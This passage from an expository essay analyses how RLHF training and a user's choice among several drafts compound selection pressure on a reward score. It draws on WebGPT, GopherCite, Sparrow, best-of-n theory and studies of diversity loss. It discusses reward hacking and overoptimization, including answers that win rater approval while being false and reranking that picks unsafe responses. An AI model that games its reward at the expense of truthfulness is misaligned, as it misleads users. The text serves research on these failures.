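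People don't always take the top-scoring draft, either. In *soft best-of-n*, the method introduced by *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the chooser takes each draft with a probability proportional to exp(λ·score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. With very many drafts to choose from, such a choice amounts to a tilt of the trained generator:

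original probability × exp(score/τ) × exp(λ·score) = original probability × exp((1/τ + λ)·score)

λ acts as an inverse temperature, and the two stages' inverse temperatures add. Choosing among only four drafts can make an output at most four times as likely, so the sum is an upper limit on what the nurse could achieve.

In an energy-based model, the probability of an output is proportional to exp(−energy), so adding two energies multiplies the corresponding unnormalized probabilities (Dai and Du, 2026, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*). If each energy represents a requirement, an output has to satisfy both to remain likely. *PoEM* (2026) uses the same principle to predict the result of training on a weighted sum of rewards, by combining models already trained on the separate rewards. When both rewards are the same approval score, combining them makes the existing requirement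 stricter without adding a new one.

When scores are normally distributed, adding inverse temperatures means that the distance d, the square root of KL divergence, adds exactly. Suppose training shifts the average score by three standard deviations and a soft choice shifts it by one more. The KL divergence in nats is half the square of the shift, so it is 4.5 for training, 0.5 for the choice and 8 for both together. The corresponding distances are 2.12, 0.71 and 2.83. Gao and colleagues had assumed that distances add in this way when they estimated the benefit of repeated rounds of training with fresh labels. If the user's choice depended on something unrelated to the score, the divergences would add instead, and the total distance would be less than the sum of the two.

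Best-of-N fits the same pattern if the logarithm of rank replaces the score. Sessa and colleagues show that, apart from a correction for repeated outputs, best-of-N is a tilt by log rank with inverse temperature N − 1. Best-of-16 training therefore has an inverse temperature of 15, and a choice among four has one of 3. Together they are equivalent to best-of-64, which has an inverse temperature of 63. Adding 15 and 3 gives only 18 because the two are on different scales. The nurse ranks her drafts only against others from the trained generator, where a draft with original rank u has rank u¹⁶ and so a log rank sixteen times as large. On the original scale, her inverse temperature is 16 × 3 = 48, and 15 + 48 = 63.

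This also explains why the combination makes ordinary drafts so unlikely. If the nurse chose among four drafts from the original generator, her choice would make a middling draft half as likely. When she chooses among four from the trained generator, her choice makes the same draft some 70 trillion times less likely than training had already made it, because it could win only if all four drafts were middling or worse.

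*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows what a much stronger tilt can do to text. Its method starts with a model trained at one inverse temperature and imitates training at a multiple of it. The method takes the ratio of the model's probabilities after training to those before, and raises it to a chosen power. A power of 2 corresponds to a second selection by the same score, as strong as training. In one demonstration, someone asks a chat model how to make a fake credit card. At power 1 the model advises against it, but at power 10 the refusal has run-together words and starts to lose coherence. Some of the damage may have come from applying the power token by token, which only approximates a tilt of whole answers.

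A choice by the same score also overrides the penalty τ that the developer put on each nat of KL divergence in training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any departure from the ideal tilt lowers score − τ × KL by τ times the new distribution's divergence from the tilt. In the example above, the nurse's pick raises the score by 1.03 but adds 3.72 nats, which carry a penalty of 1.24 at τ = 1/3. Her pick therefore lowers the developer's own measure, score − τ × KL, by 0.21.

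### Two helpful selections that do harm together

Whether the extra distance lowers true quality depends on where true quality peaks. With best-of-m training, the generator and the pick together are best-of-mn, so the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, R = d(a − b·d), also covers the combination. With a = 1 and b = 0.35, values invented to put the peak early, the peak is at about 2.0 nats, or twenty options.

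| Selection | KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 training alone | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| Best-of-4 pick alone | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Both | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.67 |

Either selection alone stops short of the peak, but the two together go past it. A pick that would have improved the original generator's advice by 0.57 makes the trained generator's advice worse by 0.04. The nurse still gets better advice than the pick alone would have given her, but slightly worse advice than the trained generator's first draft. Most of this loss comes from the cross term. If the divergences had added, to 2.47 nats, the gain would have been 0.707, compared with 0.712 from training alone, a loss about an eighth as large.

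The curve is a parabola in d, so it is symmetric about its peak, and a further pick lowers quality whenever the midpoint between the distances before and after it lies beyond the peak. With these values, a choice among four starts to lower quality once training is equivalent to picking from about eleven options, even though the peak is at twenty. A developer could therefore stop training well before the peak found in tests of single drafts and still make users worse off by offering them a choice.

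The example relies on strong assumptions. Training has to reproduce best-of-16 exactly, not just match its average score or KL divergence. The live choice has to follow the same score without noise, and the curve has to keep its shape up to 64 options. Neither formula that Gao and colleagues fitted covers reinforcement learning followed by a live choice. Nats are also not comparable between methods, so the 8.22 nats from the tilt example cannot be used in the best-of-n curve.

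The early peak matters just as much. With b = 0.2, the value used earlier, the peak is at about 1,400 options, and the nurse's pick raises the gain from 0.99 to 1.15. That increase of 0.16 is only about a quarter of the 0.67 that the same pick would add to the original generator. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective declined. This suggests that real peaks can come late, though the same caution about comparing nats applies.

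If the developer tests single drafts and stops training at the peak of true quality, any further selection by the same score lowers quality, even if that peak took a lot of training to reach. The size of the loss depends on how sharply the curve bends. Starting from the peak, choosing among four drafts loses about 8% of the gain with b = 0.35 and about 1% with b = 0.2. So for a generator that reproduces best-of-m, a few extra options are usually a minor problem unless the score already fails at mild levels of selection.

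A score can fail that early if it misjudges the most appealing drafts. In the earlier example, where the score was wrong only about the top tenth, choosing the best of four at either stage alone raised average quality from 0.45 to 0.62. If training already reproduces best-of-4 and the user then picks the best of four, the result is best-of-16, and average quality is 0.43, slightly lower than with no selection.

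The two selections also draw on the same evidence. Aouad and colleagues derived a ceiling from the number of comparisons, and it holds however a developer uses them, including training a generator on them and then reranking with the same reward model. The extra stage increases the KL divergence but adds no new information about what people prefer, so it does not raise the ceiling. A developer who sets the KL budget by the amount of comparison data, as Aouad and colleagues recommend, would have to count both stages against it. This particular ceiling does not apply to the nurse if she judges the drafts herself, because she knows things about her partner and her savings that no rater's comparison contained.

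## What happened when laboratories trained and reranked against the same reward model?

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tested three question-answering systems that could use a reward model twice, first to train the generator and then to rerank its answers. In OpenAI's WebGPT, reinforcement learning added almost nothing when reranking was also used. DeepMind's GopherCite scored higher with both training and reranking on one set of questions and lower on another. In DeepMind's Sparrow, reranking helped every generator. The language models are long out of date, but these experiments measured the combination directly, using human judges.

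### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links and save quotations, and then wrote a paragraph citing them. Most questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons of answers and trained the reward model on some 16,000 of them.

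They then used the reward model to improve the imitation-trained model in two ways, by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and by reranking 4, 16 or 64 answers. With the largest model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, and they preferred a single answer from the reinforcement-learned model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than reranking alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their final systems.

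Nakano and colleagues suggest two explanations. Both methods optimize against the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, especially by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lowers the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, so a search through 64 answers explores fewer distinct possibilities.

Two details support the first explanation. The reward model's training data came mainly from imitation-trained and reranked models, so it included fewer answers of the kind that reinforcement learning produces. The researchers also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons, as a cheap substitute for human judges. They report that its score predicted human preference well without reinforcement learning. That qualification suggests that reinforcement learning exploited errors that both reward models shared.

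WebGPT counts against simple addition of the two gains, but its result could also arise without overoptimization if training and reranking multiply the number of options. In the Bradley–Terry model, the 68% preference for reranking corresponds to a gain of 0.75 points, and the 58% preference for reinforcement learning to 0.32. If these gains added, people would prefer the combination to the imitation-trained model about 75% of the time. Suppose instead that scores are normally distributed, that human preference rises in proportion to the score, and that training has the same effect as best-of-m. Reinforcement learning then gained about as much as best-of-4 would have, so combining it with best-of-64 reranking is equivalent to best-of-256. People would prefer that combination to the imitation-trained model about 71% of the time. They would prefer it to reranking alone only about 54% of the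 time, an advantage that could easily go undetected in noisy human judgments.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. The system sends the question to Google Search, generates many answers, each based on one of the top pages, and shows the user the answer with the highest reward-model score. The researchers trained the reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs of answers. Before any reinforcement learning, they had fine-tuned the generator on answers that raters approved of, so even the supervised version had been mildly selected for approval.

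Raters judged whether each answer was *plausible* (a reasonable reply to the question) and *supported* (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). The table gives the percentage of answers that were both, with 90% confidence intervals. NaturalQuestions is a dataset of mostly short factual questions.

| Generator and selection | NaturalQuestions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
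|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement-learned, first answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Supervised, reranked | 80.0 ± 6.1 (best of 64) | 57.9 ± 7.4 (best of 64) |
| Reinforcement-learned, reranked | 74.8 ± 6.7 (best of 64) | 66.9 ± 7.0 (best of 16) |

On ELI5, the gains from reinforcement learning and reranking added almost exactly. Reinforcement learning alone gained 9.9 points, reranking alone gained 21.5, and the two together gained 30.5. On NaturalQuestions, the two together gained 24.4 points, less than the 29.6 from reranking alone.

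These samples are too small to show whether reinforcement learning helped or hurt a reranked system. If we treat them as independent, the 90% interval for its effect runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 4 on NaturalQuestions, and from a loss of 1 to a gain of 19 on ELI5. The ELI5 comparison also gave the combined system 16 candidates and the supervised system 64, because Menick and colleagues reported the number that worked best for the combined system. In a separate test with 64 candidates for both, raters preferred the reinforcement-learned system's answer to the top Reddit answer 42.9% of the time and the supervised system's answer 41.7% of the time, which is no real difference.

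One result does look like selection going too far. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the reinforcement-learned generator fell as the researchers gave the reward model more candidates to choose from. An answer can be poor even when a quotation supports it. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds there. Raters marked the answer as supported, because its quotation contained the same claim, but not plausible. A reward model that overvalues matches between answers and quotations would find more of them among 64 candidates than among four. Menick and colleagues don't test this explanation.

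They did test whether supported answers were true, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers from a supervised generator with best-of-16 reranking to be supported and plausible. Other raters saw the answers without the quotations, alongside the dataset's correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.2% to be truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

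Reranking does not account for all of this gap. The original Gopher model, given only a prompt, was truthful and informative 21.2% of the time, so the full system was no worse by that measure. The full system was truthful less often, 22.4% against 31.0%, but fine-tuning, web search and a requirement to quote something had also been added. True answers can be hard to support with a quotation. For example, few web pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings.

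WebGPT did much better on TruthfulQA. Its answers, each chosen from 64 candidates, were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their own instructions telling raters to favour trustworthy sources. Heavy selection for approval can evidently coexist with more truthful answers when raters know what to check.

### Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue system built on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Sparrow used two reward models. One predicted which response people would prefer, and the other predicted whether a dialogue broke any of 23 rules, such as bans on threats and financial advice.

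For each turn, Sparrow drew eight responses, four without a web search and four based on different search results. It showed the user the response with the highest value of

e^p / (e^p + e^a) × (g₁ · g₂ · … · gₙ)^(1/n)

where p is the response's preference score, a is the average preference score on a validation set, and gᵢ is the predicted probability that the response follows rule i. Reinforcement learning used the same two models but combined them differently. It added a normalized preference score to a normalized average of the rule scores, with further rewards for valid and concise text.

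Raters compared each version of Sparrow with two prompted versions of Chinchilla, one that always searched the web and one that never did. Reranking eight responses made raters prefer Sparrow's answer more often, whether the generator was only prompted, trained with supervised learning or trained with reinforcement learning. In a second test, people tried to make the system break a particular rule. Reinforcement learning with reranking did best on both tests, and broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations in the second. Glaese and colleagues call the two methods complementary, and note that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation once, in training, while reranking takes extra computation for every response.

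The rule model accounts for part of this success. When the researchers trained on preference alone, people liked the responses much more, but the system broke more rules. Adding the rule score and hostile conversations to the training reduced violations. Sparrow thus shows that training and reranking can work well together when the score includes more than approval, but it is weaker evidence about approval alone.

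### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the results address different questions. WebGPT's headline result concerns whether training improves a system that already reranks, while Sparrow's concerns whether reranking improves an already trained generator. GopherCite's results on NaturalQuestions give opposite answers to these questions. Adding reinforcement learning appeared to lower the reranked system's score from 80.0% to 74.8%, but adding reranking raised the reinforcement-learned generator's score from 60.9% to 74.8%. Reranking must have helped WebGPT's reinforcement-learned model too, because the combination roughly matched reranking alone, and reranking alone had improved on the imitation-trained model by more than reinforcement learning had. So in all three systems, people liked a trained generator's answers more when reranking was added.

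This second question is the one that matters to the nurse, because she cannot undo her assistant's training. Her choice may still gain her less than it would have without that training. On NaturalQuestions, reranking added 29.6 points for the supervised generator and 13.9 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. The difference of 15.7 points has a 90% margin of error of about 14, so some saturation is likely. On ELI5, the gains were 21.5 and 20.6 points, the latter with only sixteen candidates, and show no sign of saturation.

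The task probably explains some of the contrast between the two datasets. On NaturalQuestions, raters found the dataset's own reference answers supported and plausible 83.5% of the time. Reranking alone reached 80.0%, which left little room for training to help. The longer explanations in ELI5 left more room for improvement. Menick and colleagues also used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions during reinforcement learning. They suggest this as one reason for the weaker result on NaturalQuestions, along with a loss of diversity among the answers.

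The number of candidates has only a modest effect on how much training adds. If, as before, training is equivalent to best-of-4 and scores are normal, training adds 0.65 standard deviations to a system that picks from eight answers and 0.48 to one that picks from 64. That difference could not by itself make a useful combination useless. Having more candidates matters most when the reward model badly overrates a rare kind of answer.

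Diversity among the responses may matter more. According to *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), reinforcement learning usually improves a model's single answers but reduces their variety, which lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Sparrow's procedure guaranteed some variety, because half of the eight responses had to use search results and half could not. The live choice therefore included whether to cite evidence, which training had not settled in advance. In WebGPT, each of the 64 attempts could visit different websites, and the reward model scored them after their findings were known. Nakano and colleagues give this as one reason why reranking beat reinforcement learning. A user choosing among four rewordings of the same advice would gain much less.

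The same reward model can also exert different pressures in training and reranking. Best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the candidates, while an exponential tilt also depends on the distances between scores. If a developer compresses the high scores into a narrow range without changing their order, reranking picks the same answers as before, but training pushes less hard towards the best ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can be a worse training signal than a less accurate one. A weak result from reinforcement learning may therefore mean that the scores were a poor training signal, not that training and reranking interfered with each other.

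### Approval as the yardstick

In all these experiments, a model made the second selection and the main outcome was how human raters judged the result. The experiments therefore mostly test imitation error, meaning the reward model's mistakes in predicting human judgments. If raters had liked the selected answers for bad reasons, the result would still have counted as a success.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence. They also found it hard to get raters to spot subtle fabrications. When raters compared the model's answers with those of human demonstrators, they followed the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training data. If raters were too easily persuaded by confident, well-referenced prose in both settings,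 that bias would have raised both the reward model's score and the final verdict.

TruthfulQA comes closer to measuring true quality, but both teams used it to test only systems trained without reinforcement learning. Their results show how far approval and truth can diverge after reranking, but not whether earlier reinforcement learning widens the gap.

### Later experiments with a separate measure of quality

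More recent work has reranked the outputs of newer models and evaluated the selected outputs with a different measure from the one used to select them. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that adding best-of-n to a model trained by reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization may worsen reward hacking. The experiments suggest that whether it does depends heavily on which reward model is used for selection.

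*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested reranking on questions with known answers, so measuring accuracy didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers drew 20,000 answers to each question from small open language models and reranked random subsets with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percent, from choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 Phi-3-Mini answers instead of taking a single answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU here includes only its mathematics and chemistry questions, and MATH contains harder mathematics problems.

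| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two. With the smallest reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while the reward score kept rising. The two largest reward models still gave clear improvements at 8,192 candidates, which is far stronger selection than any user could do by reading the answers.

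Huang and colleagues also prove a result that helps to explain how earlier training could affect reranking. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the generator's own outputs. Let C measure how poorly the generator covers the answers of a better one. To compute C, one divides each answer's probability under the better generator by its probability under the present one, and averages this ratio over the better generator's answers. For any method of choosing among samples, there are cases in which the expected true reward falls short of the better generator's by at least

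¼ · √(C · ε²)

Training can move these two quantities in opposite directions. If it makes good answers more common, C falls and reranking becomes easier. If it also fills the generator's output with answers that the reward model overrates, ε² rises, and reranking with the same reward model can't detect the change. The bound describes worst cases, so it doesn't predict what will happen with a particular assistant.

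In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied two successive live selections by different models. They drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests from the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A safety filter removed the responses it flagged as unsafe, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring response that remained. A separate classifier then checked whether the selected response was unsafe, and another language model rated its overall quality.

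With one reward model, the share of unsafe winners rose from 9.1% with a single candidate to 13.4% with 256. The score improved, but the separate quality rating got worse. When the researchers swapped in another reward model and kept the responses, filter and classifier the same, the share of unsafe winners fell to 6.8%. At 256 candidates, about 1.6% of winners were unsafe under either reward model because no safe response had passed the filter. The difference between the models arose where safe and unsafe responses competed. The first reward model ranked an unsafe response top in 11.7% of cases and the second in 5.3%.

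A second selection can either amplify or correct the errors the first one let through, depending on how it ranks them. Wachi and colleagues calculate an extreme case in which 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. With 100 candidates, the selected response is unsafe at least 63% of the time, and with 500, at least 99%. By the same formula, the figure for four candidates is about 4%.

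Neither experiment reranked with a reward model known to have trained the generator, so they don't repeat the comparisons made with WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, described earlier, deliberately used a generator without any preference training in its experiments with 44-million-parameter reward models. A direct test would take a generator before and after training on one reward model, rerank both versions' answers with that model and with an independent one, and score the selected answers against known correct ones. If reranking helped the trained version less than the earlier one, but only with the reward model used in training, the likely cause would be that training and reranking shared that model's errors. If it helped the trained version less with both reward models, the more likely cause would be that the trained generator's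 answers had become too alike.

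## How much is left to choose among after approval training?

Choosing among drafts can help the nurse only if some of them appeal to her more than others. If the scores of a generator's drafts for one request follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, picking the best of n raises the average score by s times a constant that depends only on n. This constant is the average highest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives the earlier figures of 1.03 for four drafts and 1.77 for sixteen. Halving the standard deviation therefore halves her gain from choosing, however appealing the drafts are on average.

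The spread sets a limit even when scores are not normal. Best-of-n makes a draft at rank u n·u^(n−1) times as likely, so the gain in score equals the covariance between the score and this factor over random drafts. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the factor's standard deviation is (n − 1)/√(2n − 1). Hence

gain ≤ s × (n − 1)/√(2n − 1)

For four drafts the limit is 1.13 s, only slightly above the normal figure.

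We can't tell from theory alone how much spread training leaves, because best-of-16 training nearly halves the spread of normally distributed scores, while an ideal tilt preserves it. Even a tilt narrows the spread when scores have a ceiling. If the original scores lie evenly between 0 and 1, a tilt with τ = 0.1 crowds them towards the top and cuts the spread to about a third of what it was.

### Trained models repeat themselves

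Most researchers have measured how much a model's outputs vary, which is easier than measuring how much people's approval of them varies. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) drew sixteen summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from a 7-billion-parameter supervised model, and sixteen more from the same model after RLHF. The summaries from after RLHF shared much more wording with one another and were much closer in meaning, as measured by *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

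In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of diversity, possibly because their measures suit short outputs. They still suggest that a supervised model may be better for rejection sampling, which needs varied candidates. Nakano and colleagues had already suspected that reduced diversity hurt rejection sampling in WebGPT.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later measured this loss across the stages of training by having successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 continue poems. Diversity, scored as one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of two outputs, was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than preference optimization, which roughly halved what remained. But supervised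 fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can also leave a model more varied than the data it imitates, depending on the model and the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the raters. People tend to like familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. To test for it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and compared the answers' helpfulness ratings with how probable a pretrained model found each text. More probable text got higher ratings, with an estimated weight of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the pretrained model. If approval is usefulness plus α times the logarithm of this probability, ideal training gives

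new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/τ) × exp(usefulness / τ)

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. With α/τ = 2, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes eight times as likely. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the bias is in the approval it predicts. However, the measured weights apply to average log-probability per token, so one can't insert them directly into a formula for whole answers.

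Different models may also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

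Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a suitable baseline, since any two answers to one request share a topic and often a format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original data exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but without human answers to the same requests nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive. They don't dispute that some requests produce very concentrated responses. When they asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river.

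### Spread in approval

None of these measures is the s in the formula for the pick's gain. Four drafts might use completely different words to advise the nurse to move and still appeal to her equally, in which case she gains nothing by choosing. If the drafts were instead almost identical except that one mentioned how much she will miss her friends, their embeddings would hardly differ, but she might still approve of some more than others.

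*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* compares Llama 3.2 models that the researchers fine-tuned on example answers with versions that Meta tuned to follow instructions, at sizes of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers drew ten answers from each model for each of 500 prompts and scored them with four public reward models. Differences among answers to the same prompt made up 40% to 64% of the variance in scores for the researchers' models, but only 25% to 34% for Meta's. The rest came from differences between prompts, which give a user nothing to choose among.

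These percentages don't give the change in spread directly, because the researchers rescaled the scores separately for each starting model. The spread in Meta's versions was 71% to 82% of that in the supervised ones if the total variance was the same before rescaling, or 53% to 72% if the variance between prompts was. Best-of-16 training on normally distributed scores would leave a spread at the lower end of the second range. Meta used its own data and methods, so approval training may not explain the whole difference. But further reinforcement learning, which also needs differences in score, raised the proxy score of Meta's versions only 29% to 53% as much as it raised that of the supervised ones.

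An automatic score may also understate the variety that an individual user sees. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each pair of responses to open-ended requests, and they often disagreed about which was better. Reward models matched human ratings less well for responses people disagreed about. The nurse may therefore much prefer one of two drafts that a reward model scores the same. Training on average approval puts less pressure on differences that only some people care about.

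### What a narrower range does to quality

A smaller spread weakens the link between approval and quality among the remaining drafts, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*. In the standard example, entrance scores may predict grades well among all applicants to a selective university but poorly among those admitted, whose scores are all high.

The effect follows from a short calculation. Measure score and quality in their original standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation. Average quality then rises by ρ for each unit of score, and the part of quality that the score doesn't predict has variance 1 − ρ². Suppose training cuts the score's spread to k but leaves both this regression line and the unpredicted part unchanged. The covariance of score and quality is then ρk², the variance of the score is k², and the variance of quality is ρ²k² + 1 − ρ². Dividing the covariance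 by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

ρk / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²)

Picking the best of four drafts raises the score by 1.03k on average, and raises quality by that amount times the slope ρ. The table shows the results for ρ = 0.6. Its last column gives the number of drafts the user would have to compare to gain as much as she gained from four before training.

| Spread left after training | Correlation of score and quality | Quality gain from best of four | Drafts needed for the original gain |
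|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.49 | about 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.37 | about 14 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.25 | about 120 |

At a spread of 0.4, picking among four is still worthwhile, but it improves quality by only 0.25 of an original standard deviation. The two Llama estimates correspond roughly to spreads between 0.5 and 0.8, so the narrowing in the last row is greater than those data show.

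The unpredicted part of quality may shrink as well. With the spread at 0.7 to 0.8 and an original correlation of 0.6, the formula implies that the score would rank pairs of answers correctly three to five percentage points less often. In the Llama comparison, the change in agreement with the gold reward, which was itself another reward model, ranged from three points down to two points up. The trained models' answers had probably become more alike in quality too. The correlation would then fall less, but the gain from the pick would be the same, because it depends only on the slope and the spread of the score.

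The same multiplication applies to harm. Suppose training has pushed all the drafts into a region where quality falls with approval as steeply as it used to rise. Picking the most appealing of four drafts then lowers quality by 0.25 at a spread of 0.4, compared with 0.62 at the original spread. The benefit of picking becomes a loss only if the relation between approval and quality breaks down among the most appealing drafts, as in the earlier example of a score that misjudged the top tenth. Narrowing the spread doesn't cause that loss by itself.

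If training stops short of the point where the relation breaks, a narrow spread also makes the user's choice less likely to reach that point. Suppose the point lies two original standard deviations above the trained generator's average and scores are normally distributed. The highest-scoring of four drafts then passes it 8.8% of the time with the original spread, but only about once in a million times with a spread 0.4 of the original. Offering a choice is therefore less risky for a developer who has trained a model close to the peak of true quality if the drafts are similar. If training has already moved the average past the break, narrowing the spread only limits the additional loss.

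### Putting the variety back

All this assumes that the user chooses among independent drafts from the same prompt. A product can instead ask the generator for several different answers at once. Verbalized Sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, does this by prompting for, say, five responses with an estimated probability for each. On the poem task, diversity with this method stayed at around 30% through the later stages of Tulu 3's training, while with ordinary prompting it fell to 10.8%. Asking for responses with a probability below 10% makes the results more varied still.

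People noticed the difference when they rated how dissimilar pairs of outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 when the model wrote one joke per request, 2.93 when it wrote a list of five and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling, so a plain list gave almost the whole improvement. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that Verbalized Sampling had little advantage over a simpler prompt that asks for all the answers the model can think of. On simple questions with many correct answers, up to 100 responses from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of those answers with the simple prompt and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

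Suppose the nurse uses such an interface, and her assistant can take several approaches to her question. Within each approach the drafts' scores have a spread of 0.4, and the average scores of the approaches have a spread of 0.7. Variances add, so drafts drawn from all the approaches have a spread of √(0.4² + 0.7²), or about 0.81. If their scores are roughly normal, her pick among four now gains 0.83 instead of 0.41, so the selection pressure she exerts has doubled even though the generator's weights are the same.

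The user's favourite won't necessarily be more appealing than before. If the unfamiliar approaches lower the average score by more than 0.42, her favourite will score lower on average than when all four drafts were alike. Zhang and colleagues argue that their prompt recovers some of the pretrained model's variety. To that extent, it undoes part of the selection made in training, and the user then repeats some of that selection when she chooses. Diversifying adds most to the total pressure when the new options are as appealing on average as the old ones.

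Users can also look for variety on their own. Pressing "regenerate" increases n but leaves the spread unchanged, so at a spread of 0.4 the nurse would have to read about 120 drafts to gain as much as she once did from four. Some options may be practically out of reach. *The Best of N Worlds* reports that, on programming tasks with automatic tests, some correct solutions that a model had occasionally written before reinforcement learning became almost unattainable afterwards. Rewording the request may not help much either, since Jiang and colleagues found identical phrases in responses to paraphrases of the same request. The nurse would probably get more variety by asking for the best case against moving. But if she then retried until one of the arguments appealed to her, her own selection would be strong again.

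Developers can preserve variety during training, but strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the generator close to its varied starting point, is an unreliable way to do it. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced diversity, while *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that it increased diversity but lowered the reward score somewhat. The latter paper adds a novelty bonus to the reward and reports more varied outputs than ordinary RLHF at the same KL setting, without a lower score. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several related methods, including DivPO, which keeps rare but high-quality responses in the training data.

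The spread of approval scores is the most useful quantity for a developer to track when judging how much effect a live choice can still have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring the width of the reward distribution during training, along with the entropy of responses and the share of distinct phrases. The width has to be measured across several answers to the same prompt, because scores pooled across prompts can vary widely even when every user sees four drafts of nearly equal appeal.

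## Does the live user repeat the errors of the training signal?

In most of the calculations so far, the nurse chose by the same score that trained her assistant. In reality she chooses by her own approval, and the reward model only approximates the approval of other people. How far her choice repeats the errors of training depends on which errors she and the reward model share.

### Which errors build up

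Using the two kinds of error defined earlier, one can write

training score = quality + first-sight error + imitation error

user's judgement = quality + first-sight error

Suppose the three parts are independent and normal among the original generator's drafts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The training score then has variance 3. Suppose an exponential tilt raises the mean score by two standard deviations, which is 2√3, or about 3.46. The three parts contribute equally, so the mean of each rises by about 1.15. The parts stay independent and keep their variances.

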